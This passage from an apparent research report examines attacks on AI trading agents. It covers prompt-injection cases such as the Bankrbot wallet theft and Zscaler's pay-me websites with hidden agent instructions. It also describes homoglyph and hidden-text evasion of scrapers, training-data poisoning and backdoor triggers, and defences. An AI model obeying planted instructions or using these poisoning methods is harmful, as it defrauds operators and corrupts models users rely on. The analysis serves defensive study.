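The usual explanation for the second incident, that Bankrbot again trusted Grok's output, comes from a reply Bankrbot posted on X. Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, quoted the reply the next day and added that the attack seemed to target Grok and Bankrbot. The Merkle presents his comment as an expert's analysis, but he names the bot's reply as his source, so the two are one piece of evidence. Bankr also posts its announcements from the same X account as the bot's replies, so it is easy to mistake an automatic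 answer for the company's findings.

The reply may describe the first incident instead. Bankr had already said it was blocking Grok more strictly, so the same attack should no longer have worked. Also, Grok's reply could trigger spending from Grok's wallet because that wallet belonged to Grok's account, which doesn't explain how an attacker would reach 14 wallets. The attacker may have got around both obstacles, but neither The Merkle nor SlowMist, which lists the incident in its database of hacks, explains how.

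Both repeat details of the disguised message from 4 May. The Merkle's figure of $170,000 is close to BeInCrypto's $174,000 valuation of the tokens from Grok's wallet, so it may come from that earlier case. SlowMist lists a loss of $440,000 but gives no breakdown. The Merkle also describes an attack on a platform called Echo as similar, but SlowMist attributes Echo Protocol's loss to a leaked administrator key.

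Reports of this kind often contain mistakes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. The sources contradicted two more records, and seven remained unconfirmed.

The second Bankr incident is therefore a confirmed case of unauthorised access, with prompt injection as only one possible cause.

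### Websites that ask agents to pay

In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler reported two sets of websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one site that poses as documentation for programming software. It claims that the user needs a $3 licence to fix an error, and hidden text tells agents to buy one. The same operator had ten software repositories that linked to similar sites. According to SC Media, some of these sites asked for small payments to download market analyses, which a trading agent could plausibly look for.

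The sites show that somebody is trying to get money from agents, but not that any agent has paid. The operator's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested. Zscaler suggests these payments may have come from earlier attacks.

To see whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's older Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3. Zscaler sells products meant to block this threat. It doesn't report how often it ran each model, so a model that pays once in ten attempts could have been counted as either paying or not paying. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, so Zscaler's claim that the results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" is too strong.

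The test also can't show that the hidden instructions caused agents to pay. The visible page asks human developers for the same payment, so fabricated evidence alone might have led an agent to accept the false claim that it needed a licence, and to pay. Testing the same page without the hidden text would have helped to separate the two effects.

Zscaler set no spending limit for the agent, but a limit might not have stopped a $3 payment. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the operator may have chosen small amounts to stay within agents' usual limits and avoid fraud alerts.

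A second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency portfolios, and contains hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as official when the real one was not among the other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was the only page supplied. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. An agent that saved the fake site as a trusted source could return to it later.

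### A mistaken gift of $250,000 or more

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all 52 million of its tokens in a cryptocurrency named after it, or 5% of the total supply. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) values the transfer at about $250,000, "by its own account". The agent's operator, pashpashpash, gives a higher figure in his title, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The currency was only days old, and selling that many tokens at once would probably have pushed the price down, so both valuations are rough.

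The operator had given the agent $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. Strangers then created the token and gave the agent its 5% share. The agent also began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens for people who asked it for money.

The error came after a fault in the record of the agent's conversation forced the operator to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed the habit, but its saved notes did not mention the 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus infection, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

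The operator says the stranger made up the story about the uncle. If he is right, the stranger set out to deceive the agent and used fabricated evidence to ask for a gift of $320. But nothing in the operator's account suggests that the stranger asked for more or knew about the missing record. The agent would have made the same mistake if the story had been true, so the large loss was an accident. It also wasn't memory poisoning, because the agent was missing a true record and nobody had planted a false one.

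This classification depends mainly on the operator's own investigation, although he initially suspected a prompt injection. Finder attributes the transfer to an agent misreading a plain-language instruction, whereas the operator says the agent understood the request but misjudged its own balance.

Accidents have caused most of the known harm from AI agents in general. In the collection that Wang and colleagues checked, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. The collection covers many kinds of agent, including ones that write software, so the proportion could be quite different for trading agents. It also can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

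### Stolen funds and distorted trades

In the first Bankr incident, the Zscaler cases and Lobstar Wilde's gift, the problem was agents sending or spending money, not misjudging an investment. Grok did not misjudge the value of DRB, and the fake licence had nothing to do with whether a stock would rise. By contrast, most of the experiments on false headlines and altered prices are about agents making bad trades.

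An attacker who tricks an agent into transferring money has it immediately, while one who tricks it into buying a stock still has to profit from the purchase, and by Wang and Saxena's estimate of $5 to $20 per order, there is little to take. Stealing from wallets is much more attractive at that scale, which may partly explain why the known cases involve transfers.

Transfers are also easier to restrict. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking each payment against a limit and a list of recipients registered in advance. The check could have flagged both the transfer from Grok's wallet and Lobstar Wilde's gift without anyone having to determine whether the agent had been tricked. Like the list of approved addresses that Patlan and colleagues suggested for ElizaOS, it wouldn't prevent a bad trade.

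### No confirmed case of false news deceiving a trading agent

A news search in late 2026 found no confirmed case of false news deceiving a language-model trading agent. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the search did not separately cover altered market data and could have missed a case that the press described in other terms.

A real case might be hard to recognize as an attack on agents. The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 spread after people misinterpreted a television interview with a White House adviser, according to Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026). CNBC displayed the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC, before the White House denied it. An agent that bought on the CNBC report would have acted on false news from a well-known source, as many people did, but there may have been no attacker.

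An owner could also easily overlook the loss itself among an agent's other gains and losses. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes an agent that a software engineer tested with $100,000 in simulated money. In its first week, it avoided an estimated $10,000 loss by not chasing a rise in Nvidia's price, then lost money on a series of other trades. In a $100,000 account, the average effect of a single false item in Wang and Saxena's backtest would be no more than $1,250.

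Brokers have little financial reason to investigate for a customer. Finder reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five make the customer responsible for investment decisions. The US scheme that protects customers when a broker fails doesn't cover bad trades. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, but an agent told to trade on news would pass that comparison even if it sold on a false report.

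An owner who suspected an attack would need to know what the agent had read. After the theft from Grok's wallet, the attacker's message and X profile disappeared, but the blockchain still showed where the tokens had gone. If someone deleted a false post about Norvale, the only visible trace might be an ordinary sale at the market price, probably to a buyer who had nothing to do with the attack.

Even the post itself wouldn't prove that it caused the sale, because the agent might have sold anyway. To test causes in other incidents, Wang and colleagues built two simulated versions of each, identical except that one lacked the suspected cause. Across their replications, five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. To test a suspicious trade the same way, an owner would need a copy of the news, prices and notes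 that the agent had at the time.

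## Poisoned training data

Training-data poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from, which introduces a fault into the model's weights. If an agent repeats a bad trade even when its news, prices, archive and notes are clean, the fault may be in the weights.

### How altered examples change the weights

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker gets altered examples into the data that a developer will use for training. An example might be a web page, or a headline with a label such as "good news".
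2. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the model's error on the data. It treats the altered examples like all the others, so the weights come to reproduce them too.
3. The developer puts the model to use, and the learned association affects decisions about new inputs, which may be entirely genuine.

The formula for this has two levels, because the attacker chooses the data and training then chooses the weights:

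max over P of G(θ̂(P)), where θ̂(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

- *D* is the clean training data, and *P* is the set of examples that the attacker adds. (If he changes existing examples instead, *P* replaces part of *D*.)
- *L* is the model's error on the combined data.
- *θ̂(P)* stands for the weights that training arrives at.
- *G* is the attacker's gain, for instance how often the finished model recommends buying Norvale.

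In an evasion attack the model's weights are fixed, so the attacker only has to find an input that changes the decision, and can often try several. To test each choice of *P* exactly, someone who poisons data would have to train a model on data that includes it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, lists several that try to solve this two-level problem directly. Researchers who poison large language models mostly don't try to solve it, and instead write examples of the behaviour they want.

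That behaviour can be a general shift in judgement or a backdoor. A general shift affects ordinary inputs and may be a bias rather than a loss of skill. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a strong political bias from fine-tuning data that contained a small share of poisoned examples. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) defines a backdoor by a training objective with two terms, one for correct answers to clean inputs and one for the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. Because of the first term, a backdoored model can pass tests on clean data.

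Poisoned data meant to plant a backdoor can also change how a model behaves when the trigger is absent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that learned the malicious action as a general habit when fine-tuning changed all their weights, and then carried it out without the trigger.

### Twenty wrong labels

A hypothetical classifier estimates whether a headline is good or bad news. It starts from even odds, and each word multiplies the odds of good news by a factor learned in training. Most words have a factor of 1, so they don't change the odds.

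The training set has 50 headlines with the word "loss", of which 10 have the label "good" and 40 the label "bad". Training therefore gives "loss" a factor of 10/40, or 1/4. "Fraud" appears in 2 good and 48 bad headlines, so its factor is 1/24. Another 50 headlines mention Norvale, half of them good and half bad, which gives the name a factor of 1. (No headline contains two of these words, so the factors don't affect one another.)

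An attacker now changes 20 of Norvale's 25 "bad" labels to "good". With the old factor, the classifier would give every Norvale headline a 50% chance of being good news, although 45 of the 50 labels are now "good". Training lowers this error by raising the factor to 45/5, or 9, which brings the estimate to 90%, the same as the share of "good" labels.

| Genuine headline | Chance of good news, clean classifier | Chance of good news, poisoned classifier |
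| --- | --- | --- |
| Norvale reports a loss | 20% | 69% |
| Norvale faces a fraud inquiry | 4% | 27% |
| Halden reports a loss | 20% | 20% |

The poisoned classifier labels Norvale's loss as good news. It still rates the fraud inquiry as bad, because the word "fraud" outweighs the company's name. Headlines about Halden, another invented company, get the same score as before the poisoning, so a test on a broad mix of companies would barely show the fault.

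Suppose the attacker had left the training data alone and published a false headline about a record contract at Norvale. A clean classifier would label the headline good news, which is the correct reading of the words even though the claim is false. When Norvale reports a genuine loss the next day, the clean classifier again gives the new headline a 20% chance of being good news. The poisoned classifier, however, misclassifies true headlines until someone retrains it.

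Norvale's name works much like a backdoor trigger, but nobody has to plant it because genuine news about the company will contain it. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) examines a real version of this attack, in which a harmless-looking word appears in a very small fraction of the fine-tuning examples for tasks such as sentiment prediction.

### The 250-document study

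*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on far more text. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

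Researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and they could measure it without any further training.

They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger phrase already indicates clearly degraded text. The table shows the results for 250 poisoned documents, with each model size trained on its standard amount of text. The increases are approximate readings from a chart Anthropic published with the study.

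| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Poisoned share | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The smallest model was the least affected, whereas it should have been the most affected if clean text diluted the poison. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

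In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate.

The gibberish test doesn't show that 250 poisoned documents could make a trading agent place a harmful trade. An agent that returned gibberish would produce no valid order, and its owner would probably notice. To buy Norvale at the wrong moment, the agent would have to return a well-formed answer that suits the day's input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection about data theft, pointing out that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could install such a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

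The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean text weakened this backdoor.

### Is 250 a general threshold?

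Later experiments support the idea that the count matters, but they don't support 250 as the number for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, and followed it through the later stages of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

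When the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 short documents, the backdoor survived. One of the triggers was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. With this trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). Counting a prompt as a success if any of the 32 attempts worked favours the attacker, since an 8% chance per attempt on every prompt would be enough to reach 92.7%.

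The other trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker has to plant in the agent's input. Its success rate was only 10.5% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared in response to 1.4% of prompts.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore reliably produced gibberish in one study but rarely produced a working command in the other. This suggests that complex behaviour needs more poison, but the comparison is rough. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and results vary between runs. At the 0.1% level, one run reached 20.0% while the average of three was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also don't report testing the stronger trigger with so few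 documents.

The stronger trigger is more relevant to trading. A company's name is ordinary text that appears in news feeds every day, so an attacker who tied a backdoor to it would not need access to the agent's input.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but found a higher threshold. It reports 161 runs that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor in how an agent calls its tools. The paper counts the backdoor as installed if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when the 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples.

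Simpler tasks need much less poisoned data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), poisoning 0.5% of a news dataset was enough for an emotional writing style to trigger the attack at least 99.9% of the time on all seven models. Across 12 models, *PoisonForge* (2026) found that the poison's design affected the outcome more than model size did. A threshold measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another with a different target behaviour.

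### Poisoned financial models

Researchers studied the poisoning of numerical models before language models became common. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression, using data that included loan assessments. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) covers models of financial transactions, where a backdoor usually needed only one to three specific tokens in the sequence.

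The experiment closest to trading is by Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*. Their small neural network read 30 days of Google share prices and chose whether to buy or sell based on the price it expected 14 days later. They trained it on data from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on the following years.

Gallagher and colleagues first used a clean model and a trading simulation to calculate how much money each 30-day example would have made or lost. They then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the 10% of training examples with the worst results. A new model trained on the altered data learned some of the most expensive mistakes as correct answers.

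| | Clean labels | 10% of labels swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated profit | $2,748 | −$915 |
| Prediction error | 2.65 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy | | Slightly lower |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, barely changed because it gives every mistake the same weight, however much money the mistake loses. An operator who checked only accuracy could miss the fault.

The poison's share of the damage is less certain. In the paper's other experiments, a clean version of the same network had an error of 4.95 instead of 2.65, which Gallagher and colleagues attribute to different random starting weights. That difference of 2.3 occurred without any attack, and it is large compared with the increase of 3.15 under attack. They report a single comparison on one stock, so separating the two effects would require repeated training runs.

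*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, cites what appears to be this experiment as evidence that swapping 10% of labels raises losses by more than 130%. In Gallagher and colleagues' figures, the clean model made a profit, not a loss, and that profit fell by 133%.

For language models, the evidence comes from related tasks. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples gave arbitrary words and phrases a negative meaning for a fine-tuned model. The Norvale example is similar, except that the meaning is positive. In *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (2024), poisoned fine-tuning data made a shopping agent favour Adidas when a customer asked for sneakers. Across 200 requests without the word "sneakers", the poisoned versions recommended Adidas no more than 1% of the time. A trading agent that favours one stock is similar, but it also has to weigh that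 preference against prices and news.

No published study appears to have traced poisoned training data through to a language-model agent's trades. Rizvani and colleagues reviewed more than 25,000 papers, up to September 2025, and found no earlier study that measured how much an attack on a language model's reading of the news would cost a trading system. It is therefore unknown how often a poisoned judgement about Norvale would change an order when the agent also had current prices, fresh headlines and its operator's instructions.

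### When today's false news becomes training data

The false report that made the agent sell its Norvale shares on Monday was evasion. If the operator fine-tunes the model on the year's news in December, the same report becomes part of *D*, and it counts as training-data poisoning if it changes the weights. The attacker may not have planned the poisoning or even know about it.

The model could learn opposite lessons from the article, depending on how the operator labels the data. Suppose the software labels each headline by the later movement of the share price, and the false report caused a fall that reversed after an hour:

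- *If the label covers the first hour*, the report counts as bad news. The model learns to sell on similar reports, true or false.
- *If the label covers the whole week*, the report counts as neutral. Enough examples like this could teach the model to ignore a genuine suspension.

Both labels describe the price correctly, so checking them against market data would reveal nothing wrong.

An agent that learns from its own trading record has a similar problem. If it sold at $40 before the price fell to $37, the trade counts as a success, and training on successful trades would reward the agent for believing the report. If its order arrived when the price was lowest, the trade counts as a failure, and the agent may learn to distrust warnings about banks. An outsider can trigger this with a public post but would find it hard to control which lesson the agent learns.

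Judging by the numbers of examples in the experiments, one article would probably have little effect, but repetition could change that. If 200 websites rewrite the story, an operator who removes only identical copies may keep most of them. Training data collected later from the web would include many pages that call a famous hoax false, while an operator's archive of Monday's feed might contain only the original claim.

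The nearest experiment, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), used poisoned user feedback rather than trading records to train a model to accept false financial news. Without poisoned feedback, the model agreed with the false claims 34% of the time. Adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate to 73%. This shows that outsiders can affect a model that learns from what they submit, though the model in the experiment answered questions and placed no trades.

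### Poisoning or a false headline?

The attacker's options differ most in access and timing.

| | False headline | Poisoned web text | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A public account, if the feed carries the post | Web pages that a developer collects and keeps | A firm's data, its data supplier or a feedback form |
| Delay | Until the agent next reads the feed | Until the developer releases a new model | Until the next round of fine-tuning |
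| Reach | Agents on the same feed | Every user of the model | Users of the fine-tuned version |
| Control over timing | The attacker chooses when to post | Little, unless he can also supply a trigger | Little, unless he can also supply a trigger |

Getting text onto the web can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. But putting a page online doesn't guarantee that a developer will train on it, and Anthropic considers this the attacker's main limit. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

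Gallagher and colleagues suggest that swapping labels could be much more cost-effective than altering prices, because the attacker doesn't have to move the market. But they assume the attacker has access to the training data and the model's internals, which an employee might have but a stranger with a social-media account would not.

A backdoor can be very precise in tests. PoisonForge found that backdoors affected unrelated tasks less than 0.5% of the time, and Hu and colleagues' agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. SilentCall describes less room for error, because the attacker needs enough poisoned data to install the backdoor but no more than the amount of clean data, or the behaviour stops being hidden. None of these tests required the model to trade a particular quantity or at a particular price.

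Poisoning is harder to time than a false headline, which matters to an attacker who wants to profit from a trade. He can buy or short a stock minutes before posting the headline, then see from the price whether it worked. If he poisons a training set, he might wait months for the model to be released and still not know which agents use it or when they will trade. Poisoning better suits someone with a long-term interest, such as a company that would benefit if models rated its news too favourably for years.

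## Detecting an attack and finding what was corrupted

An operator can look for an attack before a trade, by checking what the agent is about to read, or afterwards, by working out which input led to the trade. Checks before the trade have to be quick and let most genuine news through. An investigation afterwards can take days, but it requires a copy of what the agent read.

### Cleaning the text

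Invisible edits to headlines are the easiest attacks to check for. Rizvani and colleagues tested their character filter against their own homoglyph attack. The filter stopped every case and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter reverses the table of substitutions that the attack uses.

Other substitutions would get past it, such as a vertical bar in place of the lowercase "l" in "Google". A filter could turn every bar into an "l", but this would damage genuine headlines, such as one in Refinitiv's data that uses a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software". Converting only bars that have letters on both sides would spare that headline, but the operator would need another rule for the next substitution.

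Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't solve the problem either. It merges different encodings of the same character, such as two ways of storing "é", but keeps Cyrillic "А" and Latin "A" apart because they are different letters. The operator needs a separate table of look-alikes or a check for words that mix alphabets. The mixed-alphabet check would catch "Nvidia" with one Cyrillic letter, but it would miss Exxon Mobil's ticker symbol, XOM, written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Checking the whole headline for mixed alphabets would still find the Cyrillic word among the English ones.

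Text can also be hidden in several ways. Some functions for extracting a page's visible text drop words marked as not displayed, but keep words in a font of size zero or in the background colour. A more general check compares the text in the page's code with the text a reader sees, which software can recover from an image of the page. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both versions, but cite a study in which reading text from images wasn't a very reliable defence.

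They also checked the default settings of four common scraping tools in mid-2025. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio left hidden text in place. According to the paper's appendix, newspaper3k removed only some of it, although the main text describes the tool as stripping hidden text. None of the four corrected look-alike characters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB and the backtesting program Backtrader did little or no cleaning of their own. The researchers notified the platforms' maintainers in September 2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

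The model's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Hidden text raised o3's stated confidence by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an alarm triggered by a drop in confidence would have missed many of the attacks.

### What a text filter can't tell

Fabricated news needs no invisible characters and contains no commands. Wang and Saxena argue that several defences against prompt injection, including StruQ and Jatmo, would miss it because they target text that works as an instruction. This follows from the design of those defences, but the researchers did not run any of them on their false reports. An instruction detector might have caught some of the selective-evidence texts, which tell the agent to consider only certain facts.

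A filter could instead drop reports that don't name a company, but an attacker could get past it by adding the stock's ticker symbol. The two texts that changed every decision in the benchmark refer only to "this company" or "the firm's CFO", so the filter would have stopped both. When Wang and Saxena added the ticker, the texts still changed every decision on all 15 stocks.

They also argue that a false report that a chief executive has been arrested can have exactly the same wording as a true one. Any filter that reads only a single item's text must treat the two identically, so it can't block the false report without blocking the true one.

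A standard result in statistics extends this to texts that are similar but not identical:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

Here *d* measures how differently false and genuine reports are worded. It is the largest gap, over all groups of texts, between the share of false reports that fall in the group and the share of genuine reports that do. If both kinds have the same mix of wordings, *d* is 0, and the filter does no better than flagging reports at random. If 80% of false reports contain a mistake that only 5% of genuine reports contain, *d* is at least 0.75, and a filter that looks for the mistake works well.

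The argument therefore depends on how closely false reports resemble genuine ones, which Wang and Saxena did not measure. They point out that genuine breaking news also has the named sources and signs of urgency that made some of their false reports effective. But those are features the agent responds to, and a filter might find other differences, such as a careless forger getting an executive's title wrong or naming a regulator that doesn't supervise banks.

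A careful forger can copy a genuine report and change the company's name or, as AutoRedTrader does, rewrite the text until it passes a detector. The argument therefore applies mainly to attackers who make an effort. It also covers only filters that read one item at a time before anyone has verified the story, not filters that also check for a denial elsewhere in the feed.

Wang and Saxena say that catching more of these false reports means wrongly flagging a comparable share of genuine news. Whether that is true depends on which genuine news the operator counts. If five of 10,000 genuine items are reports of an arrest or a sudden resignation, a filter that blocks every report of this kind stops all such hoaxes with a false-positive rate of only 0.05%. But it also blocks all five true reports, which may be the ones the agent most needs. The operator would have to measure false positives on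 breaking news separately to see this.

### Checks that use more than the text

An operator can also compare a report with other information, or limit what the agent may do until someone confirms the report. Most of these checks are still proposals.

| Check | Evidence from trading agents | Delay | Cost when the news is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price history | One test on Bitcoin | Very short | Not measured |
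| Independent sources | None | Until another source reports the story | A later trade, often at a worse price |
| Filings signed by the company | None | Often days | No trade on news that the company hasn't filed |
| Limit on the position | None | Little or none | A smaller gain, or a slower exit |
| Summary by a central aggregator | Tests with mixed results | Extra model calls | Not measured on surprising news |

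Liu and colleagues gave the agent in AutoRedTrader a summary of recent market behaviour before each decision. Their software takes a window of past prices, such as the last 30 trading days, and calculates returns, volatility, the largest recent fall, the gap between short-term and long-term trends, and a score for unusual movements. It then finds similar past periods and adds what happened after them. The summary doesn't identify false articles, so the agent has to judge whether an article fits the market data.

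| | Without price summary | With price summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of retrieved items that were false | 69.00% | 41.66% |
| Decisions changed by the attack | 26.67% (16 of 60) | 18.33% (11 of 60) |
| Cumulative return | 22.27% | 32.26% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the summary makes the agent more robust, but the agent may only have read fewer false articles. If it retrieved 300 items in each test, about 207 were false without the summary and 125 with it. The attack then changed 7.7 decisions per 100 false items without the summary and 8.8 with it, so there is no sign that the summary helped the agent resist the false articles it did read. Liu and colleagues don't explain why a price summary would change what the search returns. The five-day difference could also be chance.

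Liu and colleagues don't report testing the summary on clean news, so it is unknown whether it makes decisions worse when the news is true. It is also unclear which clean decisions they used for comparison. If those came from the agent without the summary, the summary itself may have caused some of the 11 changes.

Past prices are most useful for catching false claims about the market, such as a report that Norvale's shares have been falling for weeks. They can't show whether a regulator suspended the bank's licence this morning. A true report of a suspension would be as surprising, given the price history, as a false one, so an agent that relied heavily on this check would react slowly to both.

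The agent could wait until a second, independent source confirms a story. In their earlier review of 15 academic trading designs, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets. They recommend doing both but have not tested this. The nearest evidence is Zscaler's experiment with a fake DeBank site, which no model accepted as official when the real site was also among its sources. However, identifying the genuine website is easier than determining whether an event happened.

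Waiting five minutes would have been enough to see AP's denial in 2013. The tariff rumour of April 2025 would have been harder to catch by counting outlets, because Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. An agent would have found reports from two respected outlets that shared one origin. To discover this, it would need to trace each report back to its source, and by then faster traders might already have moved the price if the story was true.

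*Signed filings.* An agent could act only on claims that the company has confirmed, for example in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of filings. An agent could already look up a filing there, but the infrastructure for signed announcements in general doesn't exist yet, as Wang and Saxena say. The larger problem is delay, because US companies generally have four business days to report a major event. Some true news, such as a takeover rumour, may not appear in a filing at all.

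A signature also proves only who sent a message. Requiring Emulex's signature would have stopped the false press release issued in the company's name in 2000. But the hackers in 2013 used AP's real account, so their tweet would have passed a check on the account.

An operator could set a position limit that caps how much of the portfolio the agent can trade on one unverified item. The agent in Wang and Saxena's backtest had $20,000 to spend and spent about $16,000 of it after each bullish item. A cap of 10% would have reduced that to $2,000. The agent would then lose $100 instead of $800 if the price fell by 5%, but it would also gain only $100 instead of $800 if the report was true and the price rose by 5%.

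The cap therefore limits the worst loss, but it raises the average profit only if the agent's trades on unverified news lose money overall. It can also cost the agent money when it needs to sell. If Norvale really had lost its licence, an agent that could sell only five of its 50 shares would be left with 45. A cap on each news item would not stop an attacker who posts ten items, so the cap would have to apply to the total position based on unverified news.

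Wang and Saxena's benchmark includes an example defence that combines several of these ideas. It filters the text, gives each item a trust score based on market indicators, company names and agreement between sources, and sets a lower cap for items with a lower score. Wang and Saxena don't report any results for it.

### Putting the limits outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, universities and other organisations, argues that separate software should check each of an agent's actions against written rules before allowing it, so that the rules still apply even if an attacker has completely misled the model. The paper compares the model to a program that an operating system doesn't trust.

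The paper recommends three mechanisms: separating instructions from data, giving an agent only the access it needs, and tracking where information came from. It analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including coding assistants and ChatGPT, to show how these mechanisms could have prevented them. None of the attacks involved trading, and the paper doesn't test any defences.

Limiting an agent's access, for example to a list of approved addresses, protects better against theft than against bad trades, because the operator wants the agent to be able to make trades such as selling 50 Norvale shares. Separating instructions from data isn't enough either. As the paper acknowledges, false data can still mislead an agent that ignores every command in it.

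Tracking where information came from fits the problem better. The software could label each news item with its source, give each order the labels of everything the model read, and restrict orders that depend on unverified posts. But a language model mixes all its inputs, so the software can't tell which ones affected an order and has to attach every label to every order. If the agent reads one anonymous post a day, all its orders count as unverified.

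*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests further research into removing an input and measuring how the agent's actions change. For Norvale, the software could run the model once with all the news and once with only the verified items. The order would go through in full if the agent sells both times, but the cap would apply if it sells only after reading the unverified post. This would need a second model call for each decision, and it would still need testing on both attacks and genuine news.

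The paper warns against using a second language model to enforce the rules, because adversarial text could mislead that model too. Enforcing them with ordinary software can also leave gaps. When the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. To avoid a similar gap, a trading limit would have to cover every account and tool the agent can use to place an order.

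### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 news item in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches 90% of false items but wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million items, the result would be:

| | False items | Genuine items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |

The detector raises 10,089 alarms, 90 of them correct, or roughly 1 in 112. Catching every false item would improve this only to about 1 in 101, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would improve it to about 1 in 12.

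The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the true rate may vary widely between sources. If 1 in 100 anonymous posts about sudden arrests is false, almost half of the same detector's alarms on those posts would be correct. Checking only the riskiest items would therefore produce fewer false alarms, although an attacker could switch to a type of story the operator doesn't check.

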